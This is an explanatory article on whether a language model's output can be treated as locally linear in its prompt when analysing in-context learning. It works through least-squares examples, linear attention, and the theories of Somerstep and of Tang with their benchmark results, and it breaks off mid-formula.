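# Treating a language model's response as locally linear when analysing in-context learning

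## In-context learning and what the linear assumption says

In-context learning is the ability of a language model to do a task from examples or instructions in its prompt, with its weights unchanged. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the text so far. Its weights are the numbers it acquired in training. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) gives the prompt "maison → house, chat → cat, chien →", which a model such as GPT-3 can complete with "dog". The prompt doesn't name the task, so the model has to infer from two pairs of words that it should translate French into English.

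Each worked pair in such a prompt is a demonstration, and the unanswered item at the end is the query, written q. According to *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2023), Brown and colleagues introduced the term in-context learning in 2020. The original definition also allowed a plain-language instruction instead of demonstrations or alongside them.

It is hard to analyse how a network with frozen weights learns in context, because its output depends on the whole prompt through many nonlinear layers. One simplification is to fix the query and treat the output as a linear function of the rest of the prompt, with coefficients that depend on the query. Some researchers make this assumption because it makes the theory easier, some think it is roughly true of trained models, and others think it misrepresents in-context learning.

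### Embeddings, logits and gradients

A language model first turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into an embedding, a vector that represents the token inside the model. In Llama 3.2 3B, one of the models that Golden (2025) analysed in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, that vector has 3,072 entries. The vectors of a 100-token prompt, joined end to end, form a single point in a space of 307,200 dimensions. We write z for the embedding of the prompt without the query. Two different sets of demonstrations then give two values of z, and we can measure the distance between them.

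Actual prompts occupy isolated points in this space. Replacing "chat" with "cheval" makes z jump, and no French word lies a tenth of the way from one to the other. The network can still process the vectors in between, so its output has a slope wherever the function is smooth. Most of the dispute is about whether that slope helps predict how the output changes over a whole jump.

Analysts often measure the model's output as a logit, its score for an answer before conversion to a probability. For a probability p, the logit is log(p/(1−p)), which can take any real value, while p stays between 0 and 1. This makes the logit a more natural target for a linear model, as *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) notes, because any sloped line eventually leaves the interval from 0 to 1. A model that is exactly linear in logits is curved in probabilities, since adding 1 to the logit raises a probability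 of 0.5 to 0.73 but raises 0.9 only to 0.96.

The gradient of a single output lists how fast that output changes as each entry of z changes. When there are several outputs, their gradients form the rows of the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every input. In Llama 3.2 3B, each input token's vector and the final layer's output vector both have 3,072 entries, so each input token contributes a 3,072 by 3,072 block of derivatives.

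### The assumption

Under the local linear assumption, for a fixed query q, the output is

f(z; q) = a(q)·z + b(q)

for every z within some region. Here a(q) is a vector with one coefficient for each entry of z, the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products, and b(q) is a constant. (A mathematician would call a function with a constant term affine. The literature mostly just writes "linear".) The query-dependent parameters a(q) and b(q) may depend on q in any way whatever, however tangled. They may not change when z changes.

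We can test this restriction by swapping demonstrations. Suppose swapping the first demonstration for another raises the logit by 0.5, and swapping the second raises it by 0.3. If all four prompts lie in the region, swapping both must raise the logit by 0.8. If it rises by 1.5 instead, the two demonstrations interact and the assumption is false in that region.

The formula is a general form that belongs to no particular paper. Its closest published match comes from Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Linear-Time Demonstration Selection for In-Context Learning via Gradient Estimation*, who wanted a fast way to choose good demonstrations from a large pool. They pick an anchor prompt S₀, compute the model's output and gradient there, and write the output for any other prompt S with the same query x as

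f(φ(S, x)) = f(φ(S₀, x)) + ∇f(φ(S₀, x))·(φ(S, x) − φ(S₀, x)) + ε

where φ gives the embedding, ∇f is the gradient and ε is whatever remains. The subtraction requires vectors of equal length, so they pad shorter prompts. Drop ε and this is the linear form: a(q) is the gradient at the anchor, and b(q) collects the terms in which S does not appear. There is a separate gradient for every query, which makes the coefficients query-dependent in just the sense of the assumption.

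The equation always holds when it includes ε, because ε is defined as the remainder. The substantive claim is that ε is small, and it can only apply to particular models and a particular range of prompts.

### A worked example

One can view ordinary least squares as an in-context learner, as *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) points out: it takes a list of examples and a query and returns a prediction. It is also small enough to work through by hand. Least squares without an intercept finds the slope w that minimises the sum of squared gaps between w·x and y over the demonstrations. For two demonstrations (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂) its prediction is

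q·(x₁y₁ + x₂y₂) / (x₁² + x₂²).

For the demonstrations (1, 2) and (2, 4) and the query 3, the slope is 2 and the prediction is 6. If only the labels y₁ and y₂ vary, the prediction is 0.6·y₁ + 1.2·y₂, which is exactly linear however far the labels move. With the demonstration inputs fixed, the coefficients for a general query q are 0.2q and 0.4q, which depend only on q, and b(q) is zero.

The prediction is not linear in the second input, x₂, which appears in the numerator and, squared, in the denominator. With the labels kept at 2 and 4, the prediction at x₂ = 2 is 6 and falls at a rate of 2.4 per unit of x₂. The first-order approximation uses only this value and gradient, so its estimate at x₂ = 2.5 is 6 − 1.2 = 4.8, while the true value is 4.97. At x₂ = 4 the estimate is 1.2 and the true value is 3.18, so the approximation is of little use there.

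For this predictor, the assumption is exact everywhere if z contains only labels, but it is an approximation with a limited range if z also contains the inputs. The embedding of a real prompt contains both the questions and the answers, so for language models the assumption is at best an approximation of this kind.

Taylor's theorem limits the damage. Suppose the gradient changes by at most L for each unit of distance between the anchor and the new prompt. Then the error of the first-order approximation is at most

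(L/2) × (distance)².

In the example, the gradient changes fastest at x₂ = 2, at a rate of 1.44, and more slowly from there up to 4. This gives an error bound of 0.18 for the short move and 2.88 for the long one. The actual errors are 0.17 and 1.98. The long move is four times the length of the short one, and its bound is sixteen times as large and its error about twelve times as large.

The error of the first-order estimate depends on the direction in which the prompt moves as well as the distance. If the second demonstration changes from (2, 4) to (4, 8), it still follows the rule y = 2x, and the prediction stays at 6. The first-order estimate also stays at 6, because the change in the input lowers it by 4.8 and the change in the label raises it by 4.8. This move is more than twice as long as the one that produced an error of nearly 2, yet its error is zero. The bound covers the worst direction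 in which a prompt could move, and the response may be much flatter in the direction of a swap between two demonstrations of the same task.

The inequality holds for any function whose gradient changes at a limited rate, so none of this is evidence about language models. For a trained network, the bound depends on how large L is and how far apart real prompts lie. L is hard to compute for a large language model and can differ from query to query, so Zhang and colleagues measured ε directly by running the models on other prompts and comparing the outputs with the estimates.

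### Coefficients that move with the input

The linear assumption has content only if the coefficients stay constant over a region, so that values computed at one prompt apply to another. If the coefficients can change with the input, any function f with f(0) = 0 can be written as f(z) = A(z)z. For every z other than zero, the matrix A(z) = f(z)zᵀ/‖z‖² gives f(z) when multiplied by z. For example, z² has coefficient z, and sin z has coefficient (sin z)/z.

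Golden provides the most elaborate example of the point-by-point kind. For one particular input, his method freezes the nonlinear part of each operation in a transformer at the value it takes for that input. It freezes the divisor in normalisation layers and the sigmoid factor in activation functions such as Swish, which multiplies x by sigmoid(x). In attention, the model averages earlier tokens with weights that reflect how well they match the current one, and the method freezes those weights. The resulting function is linear in the input vectors. Its matrix, which he calls the detached Jacobian, reproduces the model's output embedding with a relative error of about one part in a million at standard 32-bit precision. He did this for models of up to 70 billion parameters.

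But the frozen system is valid only for the input at which Golden froze it. He says explicitly that it fails for nearby inputs and that every new sequence needs a new computation. A single Swish unit shows why. At x = 2 the sigmoid factor is 0.881, so the frozen version is 0.881·x, which gives the correct value, 1.76. At x = 3 it gives 2.64, while the true value is 2.86. The ordinary tangent line at x = 2, which has slope 1.09 and an offset, gives 2.85 at x = 3. Freezing gives an exact equation at one point but loses the information about how the output changes nearby, which the local linear assumption needs.

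Some networks have the stronger property. A network built from ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero, divides its input space into pieces, and inputs in the same piece can share one Jacobian. Within a piece, the network satisfies the assumption exactly. Golden mentions these networks as the precedent for his method, but the transformers he studied use smooth activations, normalisation and softmax attention, and their input spaces do not divide in this way.

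### Five things that "linear" can mean

Papers on in-context learning use "linear" for at least five different properties. A predictor can have one of these properties without having another, as in the least-squares example.

| Linear in | What stays fixed | In the least-squares example |
|---|---|---|
| the demonstrations | the query | exact for the labels, approximate for the inputs |
| the query | the demonstrations | exact: the prediction is 2q |
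| which examples the prompt includes | the query and the pool of examples | false: no pairs give 0, either pair alone gives 6, both give 6 |
| fixed features of the text | the rule that computes the features | exact, with the number q as the only feature |
| the input, at one input only | everything | 3·x₂ gives the correct 6 at x₂ = 2, but 7.5 at x₂ = 2.5, where the truth is 4.97 |

(With no pairs at all, the entry in the third row takes the slope to be zero.)

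Only the first row is the local linear assumption. *Landau theory of quenched criticality in linear in-context learning* (2026) contains a version close to the example, in which the prediction is a linear combination of the known labels. Each label's weight comes from the overlap between a vector for the query and a vector for that label's demonstration. The prediction still depends on the context as a whole, including the inputs, in a highly nonlinear way.

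Several results that seem to support the assumption instead describe how the output varies with the query. Garg and colleagues trained a small transformer on numerical prompts, each of which used a new linear function to label 20-dimensional inputs. They then held the demonstrations fixed and varied the query. Once the prompt had at least 20 demonstrations, the gradient of the output with respect to the query pointed almost perfectly along the coefficients of the true function. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) gives a one-dimensional example, in which 50 demonstrations are held fixed and a trained transformer's outputs for 100 different query values fall along the least-squares line.

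*Re-examining learning linear functions in context* (2024) reports that small transformers follow one-dimensional linear functions only while the function's values stay between an upper and a lower boundary. Their predictions degrade substantially outside that range. The paper argues that the models never work out the slope and intercept.

A response that is linear in the query need not be linear in the demonstrations. The least-squares formula, for example, is proportional to q but is a ratio of polynomials in x₁ and x₂. In *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners*, Vladymyrov, Sandler and colleagues (2024) proved a similar result for transformers with linear attention, a simplified attention without the exponential. The output is always a linear function of the query, but its coefficients depend on the demonstrations in a nonlinear and possibly complicated way. The local linear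 assumption is nearly the opposite, since under it the output can depend on the query in any way but must depend on the rest of the prompt in a simple one.

Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024) give a theoretical model with the same mirrored form in *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization*. They suppose that the language model's answer depends on a latent concept, an unobserved variable that stands for the task or style (their running example is talking like a pirate). Given the concept, the average answer is linear in the query. The demonstrations shift the probabilities of the concepts, and that shift need not be linear. They chose the linear specification partly because earlier work had studied transformers that emulate mixtures of linear regressions.

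In the third row, the input is a list of ones and zeros that shows which examples remain in the prompt. The linear function is a surrogate model, a simple model fitted to imitate the complex one on a limited set of inputs.

The fourth row and the first are easy to confuse because they overlap in one theory. Tang, Peng and Huang (2025), in *On Theoretical Interpretations of Concept-Based In-Context Learning*, use a pre-trained model to turn each pair of a text x and a possible answer y into a vector of K features, f(x, y). They estimate a concept vector α̂ from the demonstrations and take α̂·f(q, y) as the probability of answer y to the query q. If z means the concept vector, this is exactly the query-specific linear form, with a(q) = f(q, y) and no constant term. If z means the prompt itself, the form doesn't hold, because α̂ is linear in the labels but not in the demonstration inputs. To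 compute α̂, they average the features of the labelled demonstrations and multiply by the inverse of a matrix built from the demonstration inputs (or by a pseudo-inverse, if the matrix has no inverse). That matrix corresponds to x₁² + x₂² in the worked example.

Two of the same researchers have since moved away from that version. In *A Theoretical Interpretation of In-Context Learning via Probabilistic Modeling*, Liu, Tang and Huang (2026) write that the linear probabilistic model may not fit existing language models. In one main case of their replacement, the product of the concept vector and the features is inside an exponential, and a normalising term makes the probabilities add up to one. The probabilities are then not linear in the concept vector, but the log-odds between two answers still are, because the normalising term cancels and leaves a constant plus the concept vector times the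 difference between the two feature vectors.

### Why analysts want a linear model

The first attraction of the linear assumption is that errors can be calculated in closed form. In the least-squares example, suppose each label carries independent noise with variance σ². The prediction is 0.6·y₁ + 1.2·y₂, so its variance is (0.36 + 1.44)σ² = 1.8σ². Tang and colleagues show that the expected squared error in their model is at most K/n times two further factors, where n is the number of demonstrations, provided the features capture the task fully and the demonstrations are varied enough. One factor is smallest when the demonstrations resemble the query, and the other vanishes when the text almost determines the answer. Theorists replace softmax attention with linear attention for the same reason. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) gives tractable analysis as the reason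 for the replacement, and *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) reports sharp error predictions for a single layer of linear attention.

The practical reason to assume linearity is that it reduces computation. There are about 186 billion ways to choose 8 demonstrations from a pool of 100, too many to run a large model on them all. With a linear model, Zhang and colleagues run the large model only once for each query, on the anchor prompt, and store the output and the gradient, which they can compress to a few hundred numbers by random projection. An estimate for a new prompt then takes one subtraction and one dot product. The whole procedure takes about as long as three passes of the model over the training queries, whereas adding demonstrations greedily, one at a time, takes a pass for every candidate at every step. Zhang and colleagues report speed-ups of up to 37.7 times over selection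 methods that run the model in full.

A linear model also splits the output into one share per demonstration, each equal to a coefficient multiplied by the quantity it applies to. *ContextCite* (2024) uses the weights of a linear surrogate directly as scores for how much each source in the prompt contributed to a response. *LAMP* (2025) proposes local linear approximations as a lightweight way to audit a model using only its outward behaviour.

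However, the shares depend on which kind of linearity produced them. In the worked example, the labels contribute 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 and 1.2 × 4 = 4.8 to the prediction of 6. The prediction is still 6 if the second demonstration is deleted, even though that demonstration seems to account for four fifths of the answer.

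## The view that a linear model is accurate enough for theory

A linear model can be wrong in many details and still be useful for theory, provided that the theorems it makes provable match how language models behave. Somerstep et al. and Tang et al. both take this approach, setting up a linear model, proving a bound on its error and then running experiments on language models. The coefficients in both models depend on a latent concept rather than on the query, as they do in f(z; q) = a(q)·z + b(q), so neither model is an instance of the local linear assumption as stated.

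### A mixture of linear regressions

Somerstep and colleagues study how a strong model can learn from a weaker model's answers. Researchers at OpenAI introduced this problem, called weak-to-strong generalization, as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The weak model's answers have the right style or approach but contain mistakes, and the strong model should learn this style or approach without the mistakes.

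The theory represents a question as a vector x and an answer as a number y. Under latent concept k, the strong model's answer is

y = β_k·x + noise,

where β_k is the concept's coefficient vector and the noise is Gaussian with variance σ². The strong model starts with a weight α_k on each concept, so its output follows a mixture of linear regressions. The aim is to move all the weight to one target concept, k*.

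The coefficient vectors are orthonormal, meaning each has length one and any two are at right angles. Every pair of concepts is therefore equally far apart, with a squared distance of 2. This simplifies the algebra, but it seems implausible for real styles, since a pirate's voice presumably has more in common with a sailor's than with a lawyer's.

A case with two equally likely concepts shows how demonstrations change this model's prediction. Let β₁ = (1, 0) and β₂ = (0, 1). For the query (3, 1), the first concept gives 3, the second gives 1, and the average prediction is 2. A demonstration with input (1, 0) and label 1 fits the first concept exactly and misses the second by 1. If σ² is 0.1, Bayes' rule then makes the first concept about 148 times as likely as the second, and the average prediction rises to 2.99. A demonstration with input (1, 1) and label 1 would instead have fitted both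 concepts equally well and left the average prediction at 2.

This model fits the form f(z; q) only if z is the list of concept weights instead of the prompt's embedding. Then a(q) lists each concept's answer to the query, which is (3, 1) in the example, and b(q) is zero. The weights depend on the demonstrations through exponentials, so the model isn't linear in the prompt.

Somerstep and colleagues give two reasons for using a linear model. The first is that it gives them interpretable bounds. They start from an earlier latent-concept model, in which the answer is an unspecified function of the question, the concept and noise, and add the assumption that this function is linear. The second reason is earlier work on transformers that emulate mixtures of linear models. In *Transformers can optimally learn regression mixture models*, Pathak, Sen and colleagues (2023) proved that a transformer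 can compute the best possible prediction for such a mixture. For each concept, their construction sums the squared differences between the demonstrations' labels and the concept's predictions. A softmax turns these sums into weights, which are used to average the concepts' predictions.

Small trained transformers come close to this. Pathak and colleagues trained 12-layer models on 20-dimensional prompts from mixtures of 5 and 20 regressions. The models' errors were nearly as low as those of the optimal predictor, which knows the true coefficient vectors, and much lower than those of least squares. Among six candidate algorithms, the optimal predictor also gave the outputs closest to the transformer's. The models still worked to some extent when inputs were scaled by factors between a third and two, but not when the changes were much larger. The theorem establishes that the architecture permits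 this computation, but these networks were trained only on regression problems, and a network trained on ordinary text may do something else.

### Why refinement should beat imitation

The obvious way to use the weak model's answers is to fine-tune the strong model on them, that is, to continue its training on those examples. In the linear model, this moves the strong model's average coefficient vector towards the weak model's vector, β^w. Suppose β^w has length one, an overlap (dot product) of 0.8 with the target vector, and no overlap with the only other concept. Its squared distance from the target is then 0.4. If the two concepts start out equally likely, the strong model's original average is at a squared distance of 0.5. Fine-tuning can stop anywhere between the original average and β^w, but no point between them is within a squared distance of 0.25 of the target, however many weak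 answers there are.

Somerstep and colleagues propose using the strong model to refine the weak model's answers, then fine-tuning the strong model on the refined answers. For each training question, they prompt the strong model with a few other questions and their weak answers as demonstrations, followed by the question without its weak answer, and sample a new answer. One example asks who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*. Falcon-7B, the weak model, answered John Wayne, in pirate talk. After reading other pirate answers as demonstrations, GPT-3.5 correctly answered Paul Newman, also in pirate talk. The demonstrations only have to identify the concept, because the strong model already has the knowledge to answer well.

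Their Theorem 4.3 bounds the expected squared distance between the learned coefficient vector and the target. Up to a constant factor, it is at most

dσ²/n_re + Σ (α_k/α_k*) · exp(−ρ·n_ICL),

where the sum runs over the wrong concepts.

The first term is the ordinary error of a regression with d coefficients and n_re refined answers. With 20 coefficients, a noise variance of 0.1 and 100 refined answers, it is 0.02. The second term bounds the weight that remains on wrong concepts after n_ICL demonstrations. Each wrong concept counts in proportion to how likely it was at the start, relative to the target. The rate ρ depends on how the weak model errs:

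- If the weak model is biased, ρ is the squared overlap between its vector and the target, divided by 36σ².
- If it is right on average but noisier, with extra variance σ'², then ρ = 1/(16(σ² + σ'²)).

For a biased weak model with an overlap of 0.8 and a noise variance of 0.1, ρ is 0.64/3.6, or about 0.18. With two equally likely concepts, the exponential term is about 0.17 after 10 demonstrations and 0.005 after 30. At an overlap of 0.4, the term would still be 0.26 after 30. Rare concepts also need more demonstrations. At an overlap of 0.8, a target that starts out 99 times less likely than its rival needs about 26 more to reach the same guarantee.

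These figures describe a rate of decay but don't predict the actual error, because the constant is unknown. They are also optimistic when the noise is low. One step in the published proof can fail with probability up to exp(−n_ICL × overlap²/9), whatever the noise, and this bound is larger than the theorem's exponential whenever σ² is below 0.25. In the example, the bound is 0.49 after 10 demonstrations and 0.12 after 30. The decay is still exponential, but slower than the theorem states.

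Somerstep and colleagues concede that treating the demonstrations as independent draws is a strong assumption, and point out that their model ignores the separators, such as line breaks, between demonstrations. In an appendix, they replace this model with a hidden Markov model, in which text depends on a chain of unobserved states, and include the separators. They prove that the refined answer converges to the right one as demonstrations accumulate, but they give no closed-form bound. They also have to exclude cases in which the weak answers look as if they came from a different concept.

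### The persona and mathematics experiments

The experiments date from 2024, and newer models have since replaced the ones they used. The strong models were GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o-mini, and the weak ones included Falcon-7B, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. In the persona experiment, each weak model was told to talk like a pirate and answered 100 questions. Somerstep and colleagues refined the answers with five demonstrations at a time, fine-tuned the strong models, and tested them on 100-question versions of TruthfulQA and AlpacaEval without mentioning pirates. GPT-4o scored each response from 1 to 10 for content and for pirate style, and the researchers averaged ten scores.

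Fine-tuning directly on the weak answers lowered the content scores substantially, and more so when the weak model was worse. With refined answers, they stayed close to the original strong model's scores or rose above them. Somerstep and colleagues also compared refinement with stand-ins for two methods from the original OpenAI work. One, bootstrapping, first passes the weak answers through GPT-3.5-Turbo. The other trains on both the weak model's answer and the strong model's own answer to each question. The scores below are for GPT-4o-mini with Llama-2-7B as the weak model.

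| Method | TruthfulQA content | TruthfulQA style | AlpacaEval content | AlpacaEval style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refinement | 7.33 | 7.99 | 8.08 | 6.71 |
| Bootstrapping | 3.79 | 8.42 | 6.14 | 8.65 |
| Both answers | 7.92 | 2.38 | 8.58 | 2.42 |

Bootstrapping transferred the style along with the mistakes, and training on both answers preserved the content but transferred little style. Refinement did fairly well on both scores, but less well with a weaker teacher. With Falcon-7B as the weak model, refinement's style scores were 5.70 and 4.10.

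In the mathematics experiment, the weak models first trained on correct solutions and then answered problems from GSM8K (school word problems) or MATH (competition problems). Their accuracy was roughly 30% to 60% on GSM8K and around 5% to 10% on MATH. Refinement used three demonstrations for GSM8K and two for MATH, and GPT-4o marked an answer correct only if both the reasoning and the final answer matched the key. Training GPT-3.5-Turbo directly on answers from any of three weak models did not improve it on either dataset, and often made it much worse. Training it on refined answers improved it. For GPT-4o-mini, refinement worked better than direct training, but the gains over the original model were limited.

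These results fit the theory's main prediction, that refinement keeps the strong model's knowledge where imitation loses it. They are weak evidence for linearity, because any account in which demonstrations reveal the style and the strong model supplies the facts would predict the same thing. They also don't test the exponential decay, because the number of demonstrations was fixed at five, three or two.

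In one further experiment, inferring the concept from weak answers failed. Somerstep and colleagues wanted a model to write about women more often in 52 male-dominated jobs. Their weak answers were biographies of famous women with deliberate factual errors. When they asked the strong model to infer the values behind these biographies, it inferred toxic ones, which they blame on the false accounts of the women's achievements. In the terms of the linear model, the errors pointed towards another concept, which the right-angle assumption rules out. They dropped the inference step and asked the strong model to improve each biography. After training on the improved versions, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 9.03 out of 10 for accuracy, compared with 7.80 after training on the uncorrected ones and 8.97 originally. The share of its stories that were about women rose from 71% to 96%.

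### Probabilities as linear combinations of embeddings

Tang and colleagues set out to explain why a handful of demonstrations can be enough, a question that they think earlier work on regression tasks and long prompts left open. They write the probability that y is the right answer to a text x as

P(y | x) = α·f(x, y) + R(x, y).

Here f(x, y) and α are the K features and the concept vector described earlier, and the residual R is whatever the features don't capture. The concept vector is the same for every text in a task, so a new query changes only the features that α multiplies. In the local linear assumption, a new query changes the coefficients a(q) and b(q). The theory assumes that the same rule generates every label and that the labels are independent given the texts. It assumes nothing about how the demonstration texts relate to one another.

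The inverse matrix in their estimator stops overlapping features from counting the same evidence twice. Suppose there are two possible answers and each text's embedding has one feature that favours one of them, plus the constant feature that Tang and colleagues add to every embedding. After their scaling, the matrix is the identity, so the estimator only averages the demonstrations' features. If the feature favoured the right answer in four of five demonstrations, the estimator assigns a probability of 0.8 to the answer that the feature favours for the query.

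Their error bound of K/n times two factors is Theorem 4.2, which covers the case with no residual and an invertible matrix. In full, the expected squared error, summed over the possible answers, is at most

(K/n) · λ₁(F(q)F_n⁻¹) · λ₁(A).

F_n is the estimator's matrix for the n demonstrations, F(q) is the same matrix for the query, and λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue. The first eigenvalue is at least 1, and equals 1 when the two matrices are the same. The second measures how uncertain the labels are, and is at most 2p(1−p) for the most uncertain demonstration, where p is the probability of that demonstration's most likely answer.

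In the small case with a true probability of 0.8, the bound for five demonstrations is (2/5) × 1 × 0.32 = 0.128. The actual expected error is half that, because the bound also counts the constant feature, which needs no learning. If the true probability were 0.99, the bound would fall to 0.008. Tang and colleagues use this drop to explain learning from few demonstrations.

A rough estimate can also be good enough for picking an answer. The formula can produce estimated probabilities below 0 or above 1, but the method only has to rank the right answer first. Tang and colleagues prove that it does so whenever the squared error is below half the squared gap between the two highest true probabilities. In the small case, that threshold is ½ × 0.6² = 0.18.

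The invertibility condition is hard to meet with few demonstrations. Five demonstrations with four possible answers supply at most 20 feature vectors, so the matrix can't be invertible if K is more than 20. Even a small model such as Llama 3.2 3B has embeddings with far more than 20 dimensions. For this case, Tang and colleagues prove a second bound (Theorem 4.3), which adds a penalty for any part of the concept that matters to the query but that the demonstrations leave undetermined. This penalty can be large even when the labels carry almost no noise.

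Theorem 4.4 adds two terms to the bound to account for the residual. The first is the average squared residual at the demonstrations, multiplied by an eigenvalue that compares the demonstrations with typical queries. The second is the average squared residual at the query. Neither term shrinks as n grows. Suppose that in the small case the true probability is 0.7 for half the texts and 0.9 for the other half, but the features give 0.8 for all of them. The squared residuals then add up to 0.02 per text, so each term is 0.02 and the bound never falls below 0.04. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that embeddings often miss part of what a task requires. Adding features can reduce the residual, but it also makes the concept harder to estimate because of the K/n factor.

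### Tests on real benchmarks

Tang and colleagues tested the estimator as a classifier by comparing its answers with those the same language models gave by ordinary in-context learning. They used six models with 8 to 32 billion parameters from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families. Each prompt had five random demonstrations from the same task. For the last column, they instead chose the five demonstrations by a similarity score taken from the first eigenvalue in Theorem 4.2. MMLU and MMLU-Pro test broad knowledge, while GPQA and its hardest subset, GPQA-Diamond, contain graduate-level science questions. All figures are average accuracies over the six models.

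| Benchmark | Ordinary in-context learning | Linear estimator, random demonstrations | Linear estimator, chosen demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 74.66% | 76.46% | 78.74% |
| MMLU-Pro | 52.93% | 52.43% | 55.18% |
| GPQA | 44.66% | 51.19% | 55.47% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 55.20% | 56.13% | 61.04% |

With random demonstrations, the linear estimator scored higher in 19 of the 24 pairings of model and benchmark. Three of the five pairings where it scored lower were on MMLU-Pro, including a drop from 56.73% to 53.62% for Qwen3 8B. The average gain on GPQA was 6.5 points, but it falls to 4.4 without Qwen3 8B, which rose from 44.44% to 61.60%. The 44.44% looks suspiciously low, since the same model scored 62.00% by ordinary in-context learning on GPQA-Diamond, which should be harder.

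An estimator that applies a linear rule to a model's embeddings can classify about as well as the model itself. This supports the claim that the embeddings contain the information these tasks need in a linearly usable form. It doesn't establish that the model's own answers come from such a rule, because the estimator replaces the model's final computation. Tang and colleagues describe the estimator as a transformer in a wide sense, with a quadratic function in place of the softmax. However, the softmax is one of the main reasons to doubt that a real transformer responds linearly to its prompt.

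The gain from chosen demonstrations, which reached 10.8 points for Qwen3 8B on GPQA-Diamond, supports the similarity factor in the bound more directly. But the baseline was random choice, and other ways of retrieving similar examples also tend to improve accuracy, so the gain may have little to do with this particular formula.

To test the effect of the residual, Tang and colleagues fine-tuned the last layer of each model and measured its residual and accuracy. Models with smaller residuals were more accurate on every benchmark they report. Theorem 4.4 predicts this, but the result could also arise because models that are better in general have both smaller residuals and higher accuracy.

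## The view that transformers compute a linear rule from the prompt

Tang and colleagues replaced a language model's final computation with a linear one. Another view is that this replacement is unnecessary because a transformer's attention layers already compute something linear from the demonstrations. The argument for this view relies on networks simple enough to solve with algebra. In the simplest of these networks, the local linear assumption holds exactly if z is a short summary of the demonstrations rather than their embeddings.

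### One layer of linear attention

Standard attention takes a weighted average of vectors computed from earlier tokens, and it gets the weights by passing the tokens' match scores through a softmax. Linear attention skips the softmax and sums the vectors using the raw scores as weights.

Theorists usually write each demonstration as a single token that contains an input vector xᵢ and its label yᵢ. The query token contains q and a zero where its label should be. Suppose the layer adds up the labels and scores the match between q and xᵢ as qᵀGxᵢ, where G is a learned matrix. Divided by the number of demonstrations n, the output is

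(1/n) Σ yᵢ(qᵀGxᵢ) = qᵀGm, where m = (1/n) Σ yᵢxᵢ.

The two sides are equal because q and G are the same in every term, so they factor out of the sum. The vector m is the average of each demonstration's label times its input, and the demonstrations affect the prediction only through m. For a fixed query, the prediction is a(q)·m + b(q), with a(q) = Gᵀq and b(q) = 0. This is the local linear assumption with m in place of z, and it holds for every value of m.

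A layer with arbitrary weights can compute slightly more. *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* (Lu, Letey and colleagues, 2025) gives the layer's full output, which also contains averages of squared labels and of products between inputs. For a prompt of fixed length, the output is still linear in these averages, with coefficients set by the query. The query token's attention to itself can add a constant b(q).

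The layer is not linear in the demonstrations themselves, because m consists of products. Doubling every input and label quadruples both m and the prediction. Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023) point out in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* that such a layer can compute only a linear or quadratic function of the demonstration inputs.

The earlier example, with demonstrations (1, 2) and (2, 4) and the query 3, shows how this differs from least squares. Here m is (2 + 8)/2 = 5, so if G is 0.4, the layer predicts 3 × 0.4 × 5 = 6, the same as least squares. If only the labels vary, both methods predict 0.6·y₁ + 1.2·y₂. But if only x₂ varies, the layer predicts 1.2 + 2.4·x₂, which rises by 2.4 per unit, while the least-squares prediction falls at a rate of 2.4 per unit at x₂ = 2. They differ because least squares divides by the sum of the squared inputs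 in the current prompt, whereas G stays fixed after training.

Each demonstration contributes its own term to the sum, so the layer passes the swap test exactly. Replacing (1, 2) with (1, 3) raises the prediction by 0.6, replacing (2, 4) with (3, 4) raises it by 2.4, and doing both raises it by 3. Changes within a single demonstration are not additive. Raising the second label by 1 adds 1.2 and raising the second input by 1 adds 2.4, but raising both adds 4.2 rather than 3.6. A model can therefore pass the swap test without being linear in the embedding of its prompt.

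### The match with gradient descent

The same formula describes one step of gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks. Gradient descent repeatedly moves a model's coefficients a short way in the direction that reduces error fastest. For a linear model w·x with error ½ Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)², the gradient is Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ. At w = 0 this is −Σ yᵢxᵢ, so one step of size η gives w = η Σ yᵢxᵢ. The prediction for the query is then η Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·q), which equals the layer's output when G is the identity matrix times ηn. In the example, a step of size 0.2 moves the slope from 0 to 2.

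von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, constructed weights that make a linear-attention layer perform this step, then checked whether training finds them. They trained a layer on prompts with ten demonstrations and ten-dimensional inputs, using a new random linear function for each prompt. The trained layer had the same error as a step of gradient descent, and the coefficients it applied to the query were almost perfectly aligned with those from the step. Weights partway between the trained and the constructed ones gave the same error too, which suggests that they are versions of one solution.

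Mahankali and colleagues proved that when inputs follow a standard Gaussian distribution, the weights that minimise the expected training error of a single layer of linear attention perform one step of gradient descent. The ideal predictor for these prompts is ridge regression, a form of least squares that penalises large coefficients, but it requires inverting a matrix built from the demonstration inputs, which the layer can't do. If the inputs vary more in some directions than in others, the best weights also rescale the step by direction.

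Stacking layers corresponds to taking more gradient descent steps, and von Oswald and colleagues found that trained stacks match or beat plain gradient descent with the same number of steps. But a second step breaks the linearity in m. The coefficients become 2ηs − η²Hs, where s = Σ yᵢxᵢ and H = Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ. The product Hs combines one demonstration's input with another's label, so the demonstrations interact. The prediction remains linear in the labels if the inputs stay fixed. In the example, with steps of size 0.1, the slope is 1 after the first step and 1.5 after the second, approaching the least-squares slope of 2.

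### What training converges to

The best weights are of little interest if training doesn't reach them. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett proved in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* that it does, for a single layer, an unlimited supply of linear tasks and a suitable random starting point. They studied gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The matrix G converges to the inverse of

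Γ = (1 + 1/N)Λ + (tr(Λ)/N)·I,

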